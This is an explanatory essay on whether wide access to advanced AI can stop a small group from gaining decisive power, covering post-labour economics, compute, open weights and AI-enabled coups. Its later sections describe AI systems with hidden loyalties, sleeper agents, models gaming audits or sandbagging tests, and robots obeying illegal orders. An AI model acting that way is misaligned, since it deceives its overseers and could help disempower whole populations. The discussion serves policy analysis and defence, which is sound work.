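# Can broad access to advanced AI keep a small group from gaining decisive power?

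## The question and the terms it needs

Broad access to advanced artificial intelligence (AI) means that many independent people and organizations can use, run, modify or train capable AI systems. Researchers, developers and governments disagree about whether this access could keep a small group from gaining power that no one else can check. The question becomes pressing if AI takes over most work, because power may then depend on who can build, run and direct the strongest systems.

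One side, which includes Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, expects wide access to keep power dispersed. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) contrasts a future in which a handful of companies control superintelligence with one in which power is decentralised among people, and says he wants to put "truly general AI in the hands of as many people as possible". In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) also argue from history that concentrated power makes societies fragile and widely shared power makes them resilient. They name no cases, and OpenAI has a commercial interest in the conclusion because it sells access to AI.

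The other side expects the leading developers to pull ahead no matter how much access everyone else has. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by Rose Hadshar for the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, sets out the reasoning. As machines replace workers, income shifts from wages to the owners of capital. Small groups can carry out huge projects with AI workforces, and those with the best systems gain most. A feedback loop, in which AI speeds up the research that improves it, could then put one developer far ahead of the rest. Hadshar does not think this outcome is certain, and her remedies include sharing capabilities widely where that is safe. The two sides therefore disagree less about whether broad access is desirable than about how much it can do to prevent a concentration of power.

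Wide access may also bring dangers of its own. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the developer Anthropic, wrote in July 2026 that outsiders could misuse freely downloadable models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, and that no one can withdraw such a model after its release.

### Power and the post-labour economy

A post-labour economy is one in which machines do nearly all paid work more cheaply than people. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the technology that would bring this about "labour-replacing AI", meaning AI that would leave human work with next to no market value across the vast majority of tasks that now earn a wage. People might go on working, but few could live on the pay. Sterri writes in *AI and the Transition Paradox* that the immediate result is most people losing their main source of income.

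Machines could become able to do all the work before the economy becomes post-labour. In a 2023 survey that 80,000 Hours cites, AI researchers gave even odds that by 2047 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. When asked about the full automation of all occupations, they gave even odds by 2116. The answers to these similar questions differ by almost seventy years, which is a reason to treat both dates with caution. The survey is also older than most of the systems now in use. The definition of a post-labour economy also does not specify who owns the machines. New Atlas, reporting on the "post-labor economics" of the independent researcher David Shapiro, asked whether capitalism could hold up if a few giant companies owned and deployed all the labour power.

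Stead and Hobbs's *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* starts from the sociologist Max Weber's definition of power as the probability that one party to a social relationship can carry out his will despite resistance. The paper defines power as an actor's ability "to secure outcomes it favours, including over the resistance of others". Power in this sense is relative, so a person can lose it while keeping everything she owns if someone else acquires a tool she cannot match. Wide access to advanced AI could likewise limit a developer's power without taking anything from the developer, by making everyone else harder to overrule.

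Stead and Hobbs define extreme AI-driven power concentration by three conditions. AI must enable a single actor or a small group to acquire great economic, political or military power, or great power over what people know and believe. The holders must use that power to severely disempower a majority of people. The new order must also entrench itself, so that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. Decisive power is a narrower idea, meaning enough economic, political or military power that no one else can check its holder. A developer that had decisive power but used it mildly would fall outside Stead and Hobbs's definition, though the people it spared would still depend on its goodwill.

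No company's income brings it close to decisive power today. Walmart has the largest revenue of any company, which 80,000 Hours puts at $680 billion, or about 0.6% of world output. That percentage overstates Walmart's share of world output, because revenue includes the cost of the goods it resells.

The "small group" could be the leadership of a company, a head of state with a circle of officials, or both together. Its size is better judged by how many people's consent it needs in order to act than by headcount. A company with thousands of employees acts through people who can refuse, leak or resign. Stead and Hobbs point out that rulers and company heads have always needed a coalition of such people, including generals, senior officials and board members. If loyal AI systems took over their functions, fewer people's consent would matter, even though the organisation looked the same from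 outside.

### Weights, training and compute

What a person gains from access depends on which part of an AI system she can reach. The central part is a file of numbers, called weights or parameters, which determine how the model turns an input into an output. A language model such as the one behind ChatGPT takes in text, uses the weights to calculate a likely next word or piece of a word, adds it to the text, and repeats this until the answer is complete. A person who has the file and suitable hardware can run the model herself; otherwise she has to go through someone who has both.

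Training sets the model's weights, which begin as random numbers. The developer's computers run the model on enormous amounts of text, compare its predictions with the words that actually follow, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error. Further rounds use human ratings and practice tasks to shape the model's behaviour. According to *AI Narrative Breakdown* (Rehak, 2025), people also have to collect, check and classify data, design the model, moderate and refine its outputs, and repeat much of this work as data and systems age.

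All of this requires compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI. Specialists measure a training run's compute in floating-point operations, which are single additions or multiplications. The largest runs probably passed 10^26 operations in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs at most about 10^15 operations a second, so one chip would need more than three thousand years for such a run. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate of $480 million for training the model Grok-4. Frontier developers are organisations that train models at or near the highest capability of the day, and costs on this scale keep their number low.

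Running a finished model costs far less than training one, though most households still can't afford the hardware for a large one. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) calculates the hardware needed for Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion weights that Meta released for download. At two bytes per weight, the model takes up 810 gigabytes of memory. An H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so the model needs at least eleven chips, or twelve to handle its longest texts. These cost about $300,000 at early-2025 prices, excluding servers and electricity. Storing each weight in one byte loses some precision but reduces this to eight chips and $200,000. Full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights by training the model further on new material, takes 3.25 terabytes of memory, four times as much as running it at two bytes per weight. People who can't afford this can rent chips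 by the hour or choose a smaller model, and some small models run on a personal computer.

An open-weight model is one whose trained weights anyone with the hardware can download and run. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter that many technology companies signed in July 2026, adds that users can inspect and modify such models. A closed model stays on its owner's computers, and outsiders can use it only through the owner's service, if at all. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic still depend on selling closed models. OpenAI also has two open-weight models, according to TechRadar's *The right approach is for people to deeply control the future*.

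Developers cannot always keep a model closed. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but someone leaked them to the public within about a week. Followers can also learn from a closed model without seeing its weights, through distillation, which means training their own model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model.

### Five meanings of "democratising AI"

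Advocates of wide access often speak of democratising AI. In *Democratising AI*, Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) found that AI companies used the phrase for four separate aims: spreading the use of AI, its development, its profits or its governance. These categories need one further distinction, because someone who sends questions to a company's servers is in a very different position from someone who runs the model's weights on her own machine.

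| What a person has | What it takes | Who can take it away |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a model through a service | An account and an internet connection | The provider, by closing the account, changing the model or raising the price |
| The weights of a model, to run and adapt | A copy of the file and enough chips, owned or rented | Nobody can recall the copy, but suppliers can refuse further chips |
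| A model of her own, trained from scratch | Data, engineers and a great deal of compute | Chip makers, cloud companies and governments that control exports |
| A binding say over how developers build and use AI | A vote, court or assembly whose decisions developers must obey | Anyone able to change the law or defy it |
| A share of the profits | A tax, a shareholding or a contract | Those who set the tax or control the company |

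Someone who uses a free chatbot built on a closed model has use through a service and nothing else on the list. That use is valuable. Seger and colleagues mention medical advice for people who could not otherwise get it, and help with formal letters for those whom poor schooling has left without a voice. But the user cannot download the model, and Solaiman and colleagues note that the provider can replace it without notice. She also has no means of training a rival, no vote on what the company builds next or to whom it sells, and no share of its profit. Rehak compares the arrangement to a lease, in which users get access and the owner keeps control.

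Most discussion of democratisation is about use. *Understanding "Democratization" in NLP and ML Research* (2024) examined how papers on language processing and machine learning use the word. Three quarters of the papers gave no goal for democratisation. In the rest, the goal was mostly easier access and use, particularly for people without expertise.

Broad access means that many people can use, run and train AI. Democratic control means that the public, through accountable institutions, makes binding decisions about how developers build and use it. The two can conflict, because a public with authority over AI might vote to restrict access to a dangerous model, much as governments restrict certain medicines. Seger and colleagues think the democratic decision should then prevail, and they prefer the term "broad accessibility" for something that is only available to everyone. *Democratic AI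 is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) also uses "democratic" to describe governance, and counts two public input exercises, Meta's Community Forums and Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI, as promising first steps. Such input is democratic control only if the company has to follow it. Altman also distinguishes access from control. He writes that, besides giving everyone access, society has to make key decisions about AI through democratic processes and not leave them to AI companies alone.

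A company can share profits from AI without sharing access or control. Seger and colleagues describe a proposed "Windfall Clause", under which a company would bind itself to give away a meaningful part of its profits once they exceeded a substantial fraction of world output, for example 1%. The recipients might never use an AI system, and they would have no say over the company.

### The chain from access to dispersed power

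Broad access can keep a small group from gaining decisive power only if four conditions hold. Many people must have access, and the AI available to them must stay close to the frontier. They must be able to turn it into income or protection, and institutions must survive long enough to use it.

If each link had an 80% chance of holding, independently of the others, there would be only a 41% chance that all four held. But the links are not independent. A strong research feedback loop would widen the gap between leaders and followers and leave governments less time to react, so several links could fail at once. Even then, a small group would not necessarily prevail. 80,000 Hours gives other reasons why power might stay dispersed: AI may turn out weaker than many expect, ordinary regulation may suffice, and people tempted to seize power may not trust AI systems that could turn on them.

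Whether access reaches many people is mostly an empirical question. *Balancing innovation, transparency and risk in open-weight models*, an article from the OECD's AI policy site, reports that open weights lower the barriers for start-ups, researchers and smaller governments. Solaiman and colleagues caution that releasing a model does not by itself make it accessible, because people also need hardware, skill and usable software. Other evidence on this question includes measurements of who owns computing power and recent cases in which developers or governments opened or withheld access.

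Closeness to the frontier is easier to measure. The usual measure is the capability lag, the time between a capability's first appearance in a leading model and its appearance in a following one. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) gives a lag of four to seven months for the best open models in cyber capabilities. However, tests of released models can miss a developer's private lead, and 80,000 Hours notes that companies already use some models internally without releasing them. The extreme case is exclusive access, where only a few people can use the most capable systems. Measurements also describe only past leads. To estimate whether a lead will grow or shrink once AI does much of the research, researchers use mathematical models, whose results depend on their assumptions.

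A free chatbot helps least with the step from access to income. Stead and Hobbs describe a developer that makes its AI widely available and still captures almost all the economic benefit because of how the market is structured. Competition among users could have a similar effect. If everyone can hire the same AI worker, nobody can charge much for what it produces, and the gain goes to customers and to whoever owns the compute. Revenue figures show who captures the gains now. Experiments can compare equal with unequal access while holding other conditions fixed, but only with modest stakes and over short periods. Compulsory licensing, in which governments made patent holders share their inventions, offers a larger historical comparison.

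Protection is a separate use of access, and people disagree sharply about it. The signatories of the letter that Microsoft published say that defenders against cyberattacks need models comparable to the attackers'. Amodei replies that access may help attackers more, especially in biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon while a defence takes years. Both claims could be true in different fields, so test results from one field are weak evidence about another.

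The survival of institutions is the hardest link to test in advance. Elections, courts and tax systems developed in a world that ran on human labour. 80,000 Hours warns that AI progress could outpace an election cycle, and that governments funded by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to serve voters. But most people, including most of the powerful, stand to lose if one group takes everything, and will resist if they can see it coming. Some want to gain time by other means. More than 1,200 employees of AI companies asked the US government to help build tools for slowing development if the need arises (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Theory can explain why rulers who no longer need workers or soldiers might stop listening to them. The historical evidence comes from states that lived off oil or other resources and from the age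 of mass armies. Rulers' dependence on their people varied widely in these cases, but machines could never do nearly all the work and the fighting.

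## Theory: why people whose labour is not needed may lose power

Rulers and owners have always needed large numbers of other people. A factory owner needs workers, and a government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Those people can strike, evade taxes, resign or desert, which gives them leverage even where they have no vote. The need also gives rulers a reason to look after people even when no one threatens to do any of this, since healthy and educated workers produce more and pay more tax. If machines supply the work, the revenue and the force, a refusal to cooperate will do much less harm to the people in charge. They will then have less reason to make concessions or fund schools.

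The last step does not follow automatically, because governments also serve people out of conviction, habit and respect for the law. Rich countries spend heavily on pensioners, who do little paid work and could not strike to much effect. But this is only weak evidence of how governments would treat everyone in a post-labour economy, where they would need almost nobody's work. Pensioners today can vote, and they live among younger workers who expect to grow old and whose work the government still needs.

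### What a strike costs

Suppose a state raises 100 units of revenue a year, 80 of them from taxes on wages. If half the workforce strikes for a year, the state loses 40 units. Now suppose machines do most of the work, so taxes on wages bring in only 5 units and the companies that run the machines pay the other 95. The same strike costs the state 2.5 units. If the strikers want a single payment of 10 units, the government saves 30 units by paying in the first case and 7.5 by refusing in the second.

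The second case assumes that the 95 units keep coming in without the strikers. If the power stations depend on a few thousand technicians and they join the strike, the state could lose almost everything. Leverage therefore depends on how hard people are to replace, and a small group of indispensable workers could keep much of their leverage while everyone else lost theirs.

The companies that pay the 95 units would also gain leverage. If one company paid 30 of those units and threatened to move abroad, it would put twelve times as much revenue at risk as the strike. A government in this position might cater mostly to AI companies, as 80,000 Hours warns.

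### Three versions of the argument

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) distinguishes two ways people keep the economy and the state serving human ends. People exert explicit influence when they vote, boycott a company or go on strike. They also have implicit influence, because economies and states cannot function without them. Shops reliably sell coffee because coffee drinkers have money, which most of them earn by working. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of economic output, and workers have received about 60% of output for more than a century. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that implicit influence may matter more than explicit influence, and that people overlook it because it has never been absent.

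Competition can push people out of jobs and government without anyone planning it. A company that keeps people overseeing every decision will be slower than rivals that hand decisions to AI, and a government that keeps human administrators and officers may fall behind other states. Workers also have less reason to learn skills they expect machines to take over, which speeds up their replacement. For a time, people might grow richer through dividends or state payments while losing their say over what the economy produces. In the worst case, AI systems would outbid them for land and energy, and they could no longer afford necessities.

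*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) focuses on the people and organisations that control the machines. It argues that powerful organisations care about ordinary people because those people bring in money and can threaten the organisations' hold on power. The title refers to the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to serve their citizens worse than countries with varied economies do. AI would give governments a similar source of income that depended little on citizens. Drago and Laine would treat a shift from income taxes towards taxes on AI companies as a sign that the curse was taking hold. In 2022, corporate taxes provided 11.5% of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries.

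In their account, large companies first stop hiring junior staff, because AI does that work more cheaply, and then replace each higher layer of staff as the systems improve. Replacing people with AI would also remove one way that outsiders have gained power. At present, rich investors need talented founders and scientists, whom they struggle to identify and cannot always recruit with money. With a capable AI system, they could run as many copies as they could buy chips for. Newcomers with ability but no capital would then have little chance of displacing the people at the top.

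Dean Ball's version gives most weight to force. Ball helped shape the Trump administration's early AI policies and then moved to OpenAI to lead a team called Strategic Futures (Axios, *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI*, 2026). In his essay *Introducing Intelligence Age* (August 2026), which states his own views and not OpenAI's, he writes that political power has always rested on soldiers, police and officials, and on taxes from people who had to be willing to pay them. Kulveit and colleagues write that a government cannot badly mistreat the population from which its soldiers come, and that individual soldiers can refuse orders. Machines that obeyed every command would remove both restraints, and automated surveillance could let a government stop a protest before it grew.

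Ball concludes that people could keep voting and still lose power. Written rights need someone with the means and the motive to defend them. He borrows the phrase "parchment barriers" from James Madison, who helped write the US constitution and doubted that written limits would hold back people determined to extend their power.

The three works differ on who would end up in charge. Drago and Laine expect states, companies and owners of capital to take the power that workers lose, at least at first. Ball worries about rulers who no longer need consent, and about any company or group of companies that could control the economy. Kulveit and colleagues add the possibility that no human would be in charge. AI systems might make too many decisions, too quickly, for their owners to follow, even if each system did what its owner had asked.

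These arguments about incentives depend on a forecast about technology. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual-disempowerment scenarios, points out that they explicitly or implicitly assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stopped while people were still better than AI at a third of all jobs, people would keep much of their leverage.

### What could replace the lost leverage

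Supporters of broad access hope to give people new sources of leverage to replace their labour. One is the ability to switch suppliers, which customers would have if many companies and public bodies could build and adapt capable models. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, compares AI with railways, oil and electricity, and objects to a handful of companies deciding who can work at the frontier. A 2024 essay from Chatham House, a British foreign-policy institute, made a similar case for open-source AI, which others can inspect, reuse and modify. The essay conceded that creating new models is prohibitively expensive, but adapting existing ones can cost much less, which gives smaller firms a way into the market. Competition between developers cannot by itself replace wages, however, because customers have leverage over suppliers only while they have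 money to spend.

Drago and Laine would therefore start with tools that make workers more productive and keep them involved in the work. While people still earn, they can build up capital, data and skills. Later, as human work loses its market value, people would own AI systems, set their goals and delegate work to them. Drago and Laine compare this with the personal computer, which spread a technology that had until then strengthened large organisations. The comparison is imperfect because a personal computer could do little without its user and so made the user's work more valuable, whereas labour-replacing AI could do the work alone.

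If many people owned the machines, income from capital would replace their wages. A group of owners could also withhold machines that others need, much as workers withhold labour. Small shareholders could do this only by acting together, since someone who owns a ten-millionth of a company has no leverage alone.

They would also have to own the right assets. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that owning capital does not preserve power when technology changes fast. English landowners lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution, despite starting from a strong position. A household that put its savings into houses or today's largest companies could lose power in the same way.

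Democratic control would give people a legal say that does not depend on what they own or can withhold. But laws have to be enforced, and a government with automated police could ignore a court more safely than one whose officers might side with the judges. Drago and Laine also want to strengthen democratic institutions, but they doubt that reforms would last if incentives continued to work against them, so they want people to stay economically useful for as long as possible.

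Spreading ownership would make it harder for one group of owners to dictate to everyone else, which is the danger Drago and Laine describe. It would do less about the danger that most concerns Kulveit and colleagues, because thousands of independent owners would still compete, and each might hand more decisions to AI to keep up with the rest. Kulveit and colleagues therefore also look for ways to limit AI's influence, such as mandatory human oversight of critical decisions. They expect such limits to be stopgaps, because companies and countries that ignored them would gain an advantage.

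Ball also favours a balance, in which no one actor or small set of actors can dominate the rest, over the greatest possible decentralisation. He would reject a world where any malicious individual could easily harm millions of people, and also one where individuals lacked broad access to AI and control over the tools they use. Drago and Laine propose building defences against misuse first, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, checking wastewater for new pathogens and using AI to rewrite insecure old software. They fear that without such defences a catastrophe would lead governments to put AI under central control, and that this control would outlast the emergency.

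### One owner with most of the compute

People with the same model can still have very different amounts of power, because they need compute to run it. Suppose everyone has the same model and one owner holds 90 of the world's 100 chips. If output is proportional to compute, she gets about 90% of the output. Giving everyone a better model raises the output of every chip but leaves her share unchanged. The 90% figure is an illustration, not an estimate of who owns compute today.

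Access to the best model still raises the others' share of output. With a model half as productive, their 10 chips would do the work of 5, and their share would be 5 out of 95, or about 5%. With the best model, it would be 10%. To match the large owner's output, they would need a model nine times as productive as hers.

Output may not be proportional to compute. If each owner's additional chips are less useful than her first ones, small owners produce a larger share of output than their share of chips. Suppose one person owns 90 of 100 chips, ten others own one each, and output rises with the square root of an owner's compute. The large owner then produces about 9.5 units and the others produce 1 each, so her share of the total is just under half. She could get back to 90% by running her chips as 90 separate projects, unless each project needed something she could not buy, such as local knowledge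 or customers' trust. If large clusters can do things that small ones cannot, her share could instead exceed 90%.

One reply is that people don't need a large share of the world's output to be secure. A cheap model on a person's own computer could help with contracts, medical questions and routine business, and no company could switch it off. OpenAI takes a related position in a 2026 policy paper, quoted in Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*. The policy paper says that taking part in the AI economy "should not depend on access to the most powerful models", as long as people have useful and affordable AI that gives them real influence.

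That may be enough for a decent income, but decisive power is relative. A local model that drafts excellent contracts is of limited use against an opponent who can run a million copies of the same model to find flaws in them. Local models help people most with tasks where a fixed level of competence is enough, such as learning a language or filling in a tax return.

People may also keep paying for human work. If 30% of all spending went on human services and 70% on what machines produce, the owner of 90% of the compute would still receive 63% of total income. Drago and Laine discuss the example of teachers. Most parents would probably prefer a human teacher, but the school would need funding. A government that no longer needed educated workers would have less reason to pay for it, and parents without an income could not. The demand for human work might then come mainly from the owners of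 compute, who could choose to buy from other people.

Public shares would address ownership directly. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) presents ideas that range from public wealth funds to shorter working weeks, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026). Suppose a public fund owned 30% of the company with the 90 chips, and the company paid out everything it produced. The public would receive 27 units, in addition to the 10 that the other owners produce, but the company's managers would still direct 90% of the compute. If a public body instead owned 30 of the chips and let citizens use them, the company's share of the compute would fall to 60%. The Chatham House essay favoured public investment in computing as part of a public alternative to private AI. A public body that owned chips would disperse power only if voters and courts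 could control the people who ran it.

A free allowance of AI gives people less than either kind of public ownership. OpenAI's paper also offers credits for using its models through its own service, which *No "New Deal" for OpenAI*, a commentator's newsletter article, describes as a coupon for the company's own store. A credit gives its holder only the use of a service, and the company that issued it can change what the credit buys. The article also objects that the paper proposes a formal voice for workers without mentioning collective bargaining, which has historically given them one. This objection is fair if the aim is to replace lost leverage.

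Taxation could redistribute output without changing who owns the chips. A 50% tax on the large owner's 90 units would raise 45. Voters would do best to secure such a tax early, because in the strike example they can put 40 units of revenue at risk while wages still fund the state, but only 2.5 afterwards.

OpenAI's paper suggests shifting taxes from labour towards capital and corporate income, as eWeek's *OpenAI Warns AI Could Hit Jobs, Taxes, and Society All at Once* reported. A government that collected less tax from wages would need a change like this to pay for public services, but the change would also make it less dependent on its workers. Kulveit and colleagues warn that a state which distributed most of people's income would gain leverage over them, since anyone who opposed the government could be risking her livelihood. Even if the tax were adopted in time, people would therefore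 need protections that did not rely on the government's goodwill, such as payments that officials could not withhold from individuals and courts that could enforce them.

Drago and Laine doubt that voters would get even that far. Governments compete, so a country that taxed AI heavily to support its citizens could fall behind. They also cite *The Great Leveler*, a history of inequality, which attributes past large reductions in inequality to total war, revolution, state collapse and pandemics, and almost never to conscious political choice. Norway shows that a state can share income that does not come from its citizens' work, but it was already a stable democracy when it found oil.

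### If adoption is slow

These replies depend on voters having time to win taxes and shares before their leverage disappears. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are sceptical of the danger. They expect people and organisations to adopt AI slowly, which would leave institutions time to adapt.

In the strike example, much depends on how fast taxes on wages fall. At 5 units a year, the fall from 80 units to 5 would take fifteen years. After five years, a strike by half the workforce would still cost the state 27.5 units, and a country that votes every four years would hold at least three elections before the fall was complete. At 25 units a year, the fall would take three years and could happen entirely between two elections.

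Drago and Laine accept that regulation, sceptical managers, high costs and union resistance could slow adoption. They expect some jobs to be automated later than others, particularly senior ones that depend on prestige or personal relationships. But they think competition will push most firms to automate once some rivals have. They quote the researcher Matthew Barnett, who puts the chance that wages will fall below subsistence at about one in three before 2045 and two in three before 2125. Barnett acknowledges that these are guesses, and they are consistent with either a rapid change or one that takes generations.

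The scenario in *Gradual Disempowerment* could also unfold with slow adoption, since it does not require a sudden jump in AI capabilities. Kulveit and colleagues include a simple model in which wages rise as automation proceeds, then collapse before it is complete. If that happened, voters would have the most leverage while their pay was rising and they had little reason to worry. Meanwhile, companies that profited from automation would have more money to spend on influencing policy. A slow transition would give people more time to act, but it would not be clear when they had to.

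A government could also automate its army and police before the rest of the economy, because it is competing with other states or because machines do not form factions or refuse orders. Soldiers would then lose their leverage while most people still had jobs. Strikes could still cost the government revenue, but it would no longer need soldiers' consent to break them.

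## Theory: how one developer or government could gain decisive power

Anyone who wants to seize a country by force today must persuade other people to help. Some soldiers have to occupy the ministries while others stay in their barracks, and officials have to keep the state running. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. Mature democracies rarely have them, because soldiers there are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their comrades to be loyal too. The report argues that AI could remove this protection, allowing a very small group, or even one person, to take over an established democracy.

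The argument concerns AI systems far more capable than today's, which would outperform the best human experts at weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking. Forethought estimates that one developer could run 1 to 10 billion copies of such a system by 2030 if each copy used computing power as efficiently as a human brain. The copies could work around the clock, about five times as many hours as an employee, so they would be equivalent to 5 to 50 billion workers. This figure depends heavily on the efficiency assumption, but even if each copy needed a thousand times more computing power, the total would still be equivalent to 5 to 50 million workers, more than any company employs today.

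Taking a capital by force would also require robots. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot now costs about $18 an hour, with its purchase price spread over its working life, and that mass production could bring this below $1. A plotter would not have to automate the whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when plotters could stop other units from intervening.

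Forethought names three developments that would make such a coup more likely: AI workforces loyal to one leader, AI systems with hidden loyalties, and exclusive access to the most capable AI. Wide access would help far more against exclusive access than against either kind of loyalty.

### AI workforces loyal to one leader

Developers could train AI systems to obey one leader's every order, including those a human officer or official might refuse. Forethought does not expect this to happen by default, because legislators and the press would push for systems that follow the law, especially in the army. But it gives several reasons why that pressure might fail.

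Leaders can use their existing authority to demand obedient systems. A head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces and can present the demand as part of the normal chain of command. It is also hard to specify when a machine should disobey. Military AI systems today only follow instructions, and human operators are responsible for keeping within the law. A system that could prevent a coup would have to refuse some orders that a general insisted were legal, and many people would hesitate to trust a machine with that judgement. In a crisis, governments may deploy these systems before deciding when they should disobey. Forethought describes a scenario in which a country rushes to replace soldiers with robots as tension with a rival rises. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, without making clear which comes first, and in some situations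 the robots carry out illegal orders.

Wide access would do little about this, because a citizen with an excellent model on her own computer cannot change whom the army's robots obey. Capable AI would be more useful to the people who supervise the army, since legislators and judges could use it to examine contracts and test systems before the army deploys them. Forethought's proposed remedies mostly concern command. It recommends that no single person be able to direct enough military AI to stage a coup, and that orders pass through several officials.

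Open-weight models could even make the problem worse. Forethought wants AI companies to write limits into their contracts with governments, partly because a government cannot change those terms alone. Gautam Mukunda, in a Bloomberg column that appeared in Bulgarian as *AI компаниите се борят за властта на правителствата*, mentions a dispute over such limits, in which Anthropic refused to let its models power fully autonomous weapons. A government that could download a comparable model would not need any company's agreement, and it could train the model to drop its built-in restrictions. Closed models are an imperfect safeguard, because a company that can refuse a government's illegal orders can also refuse legal ones.

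### Hidden loyalties

An AI system has a hidden loyalty if it appears to serve the institution that uses it while secretly working for someone else. Researchers have already built simple "sleeper agents", models that hide their aims until they can act on them. In 2025 Forethought considered such deception basic and easy to discover. At the time, building it into a prominent model would also have taken so much technical work that colleagues would probably have noticed.

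Automated AI research would let a company's leader work without human colleagues. In the scenario that most worries Forethought, a chief executive first replaces the company's engineers with AI systems that obey him. He orders them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, and each generation passes that loyalty to its successor. Years later, the army buys systems that these models helped design. It may test them thoroughly, but by then the company's AI could be putting great effort into passing the tests.

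Broader access lets more people look for the loyalty. If ten teams each had an independent 10% chance of detecting it, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 65%. But if all ten used the same method and the model could evade it, they would all fail.

Auditors' chances of finding a secret loyalty also depend on what they can examine. Someone who uses a model through a service sees only its answers, and a secretly loyal model could answer normally until it received an order from whoever it serves. Someone who has the weights can study the model's internal workings. Forethought proposes also giving auditors the training data, the training code and the record of changes to the code, because some ways of inserting a loyalty may be much easier to find there. Publishing the weights alone does not provide these materials. Auditors also need capable AI of their own. If the developer's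 systems are much better than theirs, they may miss what those systems have hidden, so they have a strong interest in staying close to the frontier.

If many people use the same model, a hidden loyalty in it can influence more of them. Forethought imagines an army in which most officers take strategic advice from the most capable system on the market. A few conspirators hack the system and use it to tell all these officers at once that a coup has broad support and has already succeeded. The conspirators can reach the officers this way because the officers all have access to the same system. An army that took advice from several independent developers would be harder to deceive. Forethought therefore recommends that governments use AI from more than one developer to design military systems.

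### Exclusive access

Even if no army deploys autonomous weapons, a few people could gain an overwhelming advantage if only they had the most capable AI. They could use it to plan a political campaign, break into military networks or design weapons. Forethought thinks a small group would find it hard to take over a country if everyone had these capabilities, because groups could keep one another in check. This is the best theoretical case for wide access, but Forethought expects access to narrow over time.

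Part of the narrowing would be in the number of leading developers. Training costs are rising, and Forethought cites an estimate that the largest training run would cost more than $1 billion by the start of 2027. Developing a model is expensive but serving another customer costs little, which favours a monopoly. The first developer to automate AI research could also pull far ahead of its rivals, because each improved model would speed up work on the next. Governments might merge the leading projects to keep dangerous capabilities from terrorists and rival states, and a US congressional commission has called for a Manhattan Project for AI. A developer with a large enough lead could prolong it by buying more chips, sabotaging competitors or lobbying for restrictions on them.

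So far the market has not clearly moved towards one developer. By April 2025, according to Forethought, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever led the rankings on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. About a year later, Noahpinion's *What if a few AI companies end up with all the money and power?* described Anthropic and OpenAI as dominating the business of making and renting out models, while Meta and xAI seemed unable to keep up. But it also quoted the economist Jason Furman, who had called the leading edge of AI "fiercely competitive", and it said followers might still catch up if progress slowed.

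Access could also narrow inside the leading companies. Many employees now use models with few safety restrictions some months before the public gets a more restricted version. As models gain more dangerous capabilities, companies will probably withdraw the most powerful models from ordinary staff. A chief executive could demand an exemption by saying he needs the model for his work, and a head of state could cite national security. Senior people also influence how a company divides its compute, so they could direct more of it to their own projects. As AI replaced researchers, fewer employees would need these models for their jobs. Forethought concludes that a handful of people might end up with far stronger AI than anyone else, and that outsiders might not know. If the model were loyal to them, they could hide its abilities by telling it to do badly on tests.

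In that case, equal access to a model would not give everyone equal benefit from it. A model with a hidden loyalty could do its best work for whoever it was loyal to, and give everyone else somewhat worse work and slightly misleading advice. Those other users would think they were paying for the best system available. Having a copy of the weights would not solve the problem, because the loyalty would be in the weights.

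Wide access can still do more to counter exclusive access than either kind of loyalty, provided that it covers the capabilities that matter. Releasing a chatbot does not offset a better model that the developer keeps for itself. Forethought would ideally share general intellectual and strategic capabilities with the public, but it wants substantial government oversight of weapons research. It would have developers use powerful hacking capabilities under close supervision to secure critical systems before making those capabilities widely available. If a capability is too dangerous for the public, Forethought would still give it to many people inside the company, to its auditors, and to the executive and legislative branches of government.

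For the most dangerous capabilities, the proposal amounts to access for a few hundred or a few thousand people in separate institutions. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi in December 2025, Hadshar also favoured giving several branches of government the best AI systems. This is much less than broad access, but it may be enough to stop a coup, because a coup depends more on secrecy or surprise than on the whole public being helpless. A legislature with AI as good as the president's could notice that a contract would give him personal command of the army's drones. It would also need the independence to object, and an AI supplier that the president could not order to cut off its access.

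A determined leader might still remove such safeguards. Forethought replies that many people would seize power only if an easy opportunity arose, so sharing access early could prevent attempts that nobody has yet planned.

### A lead of a few months

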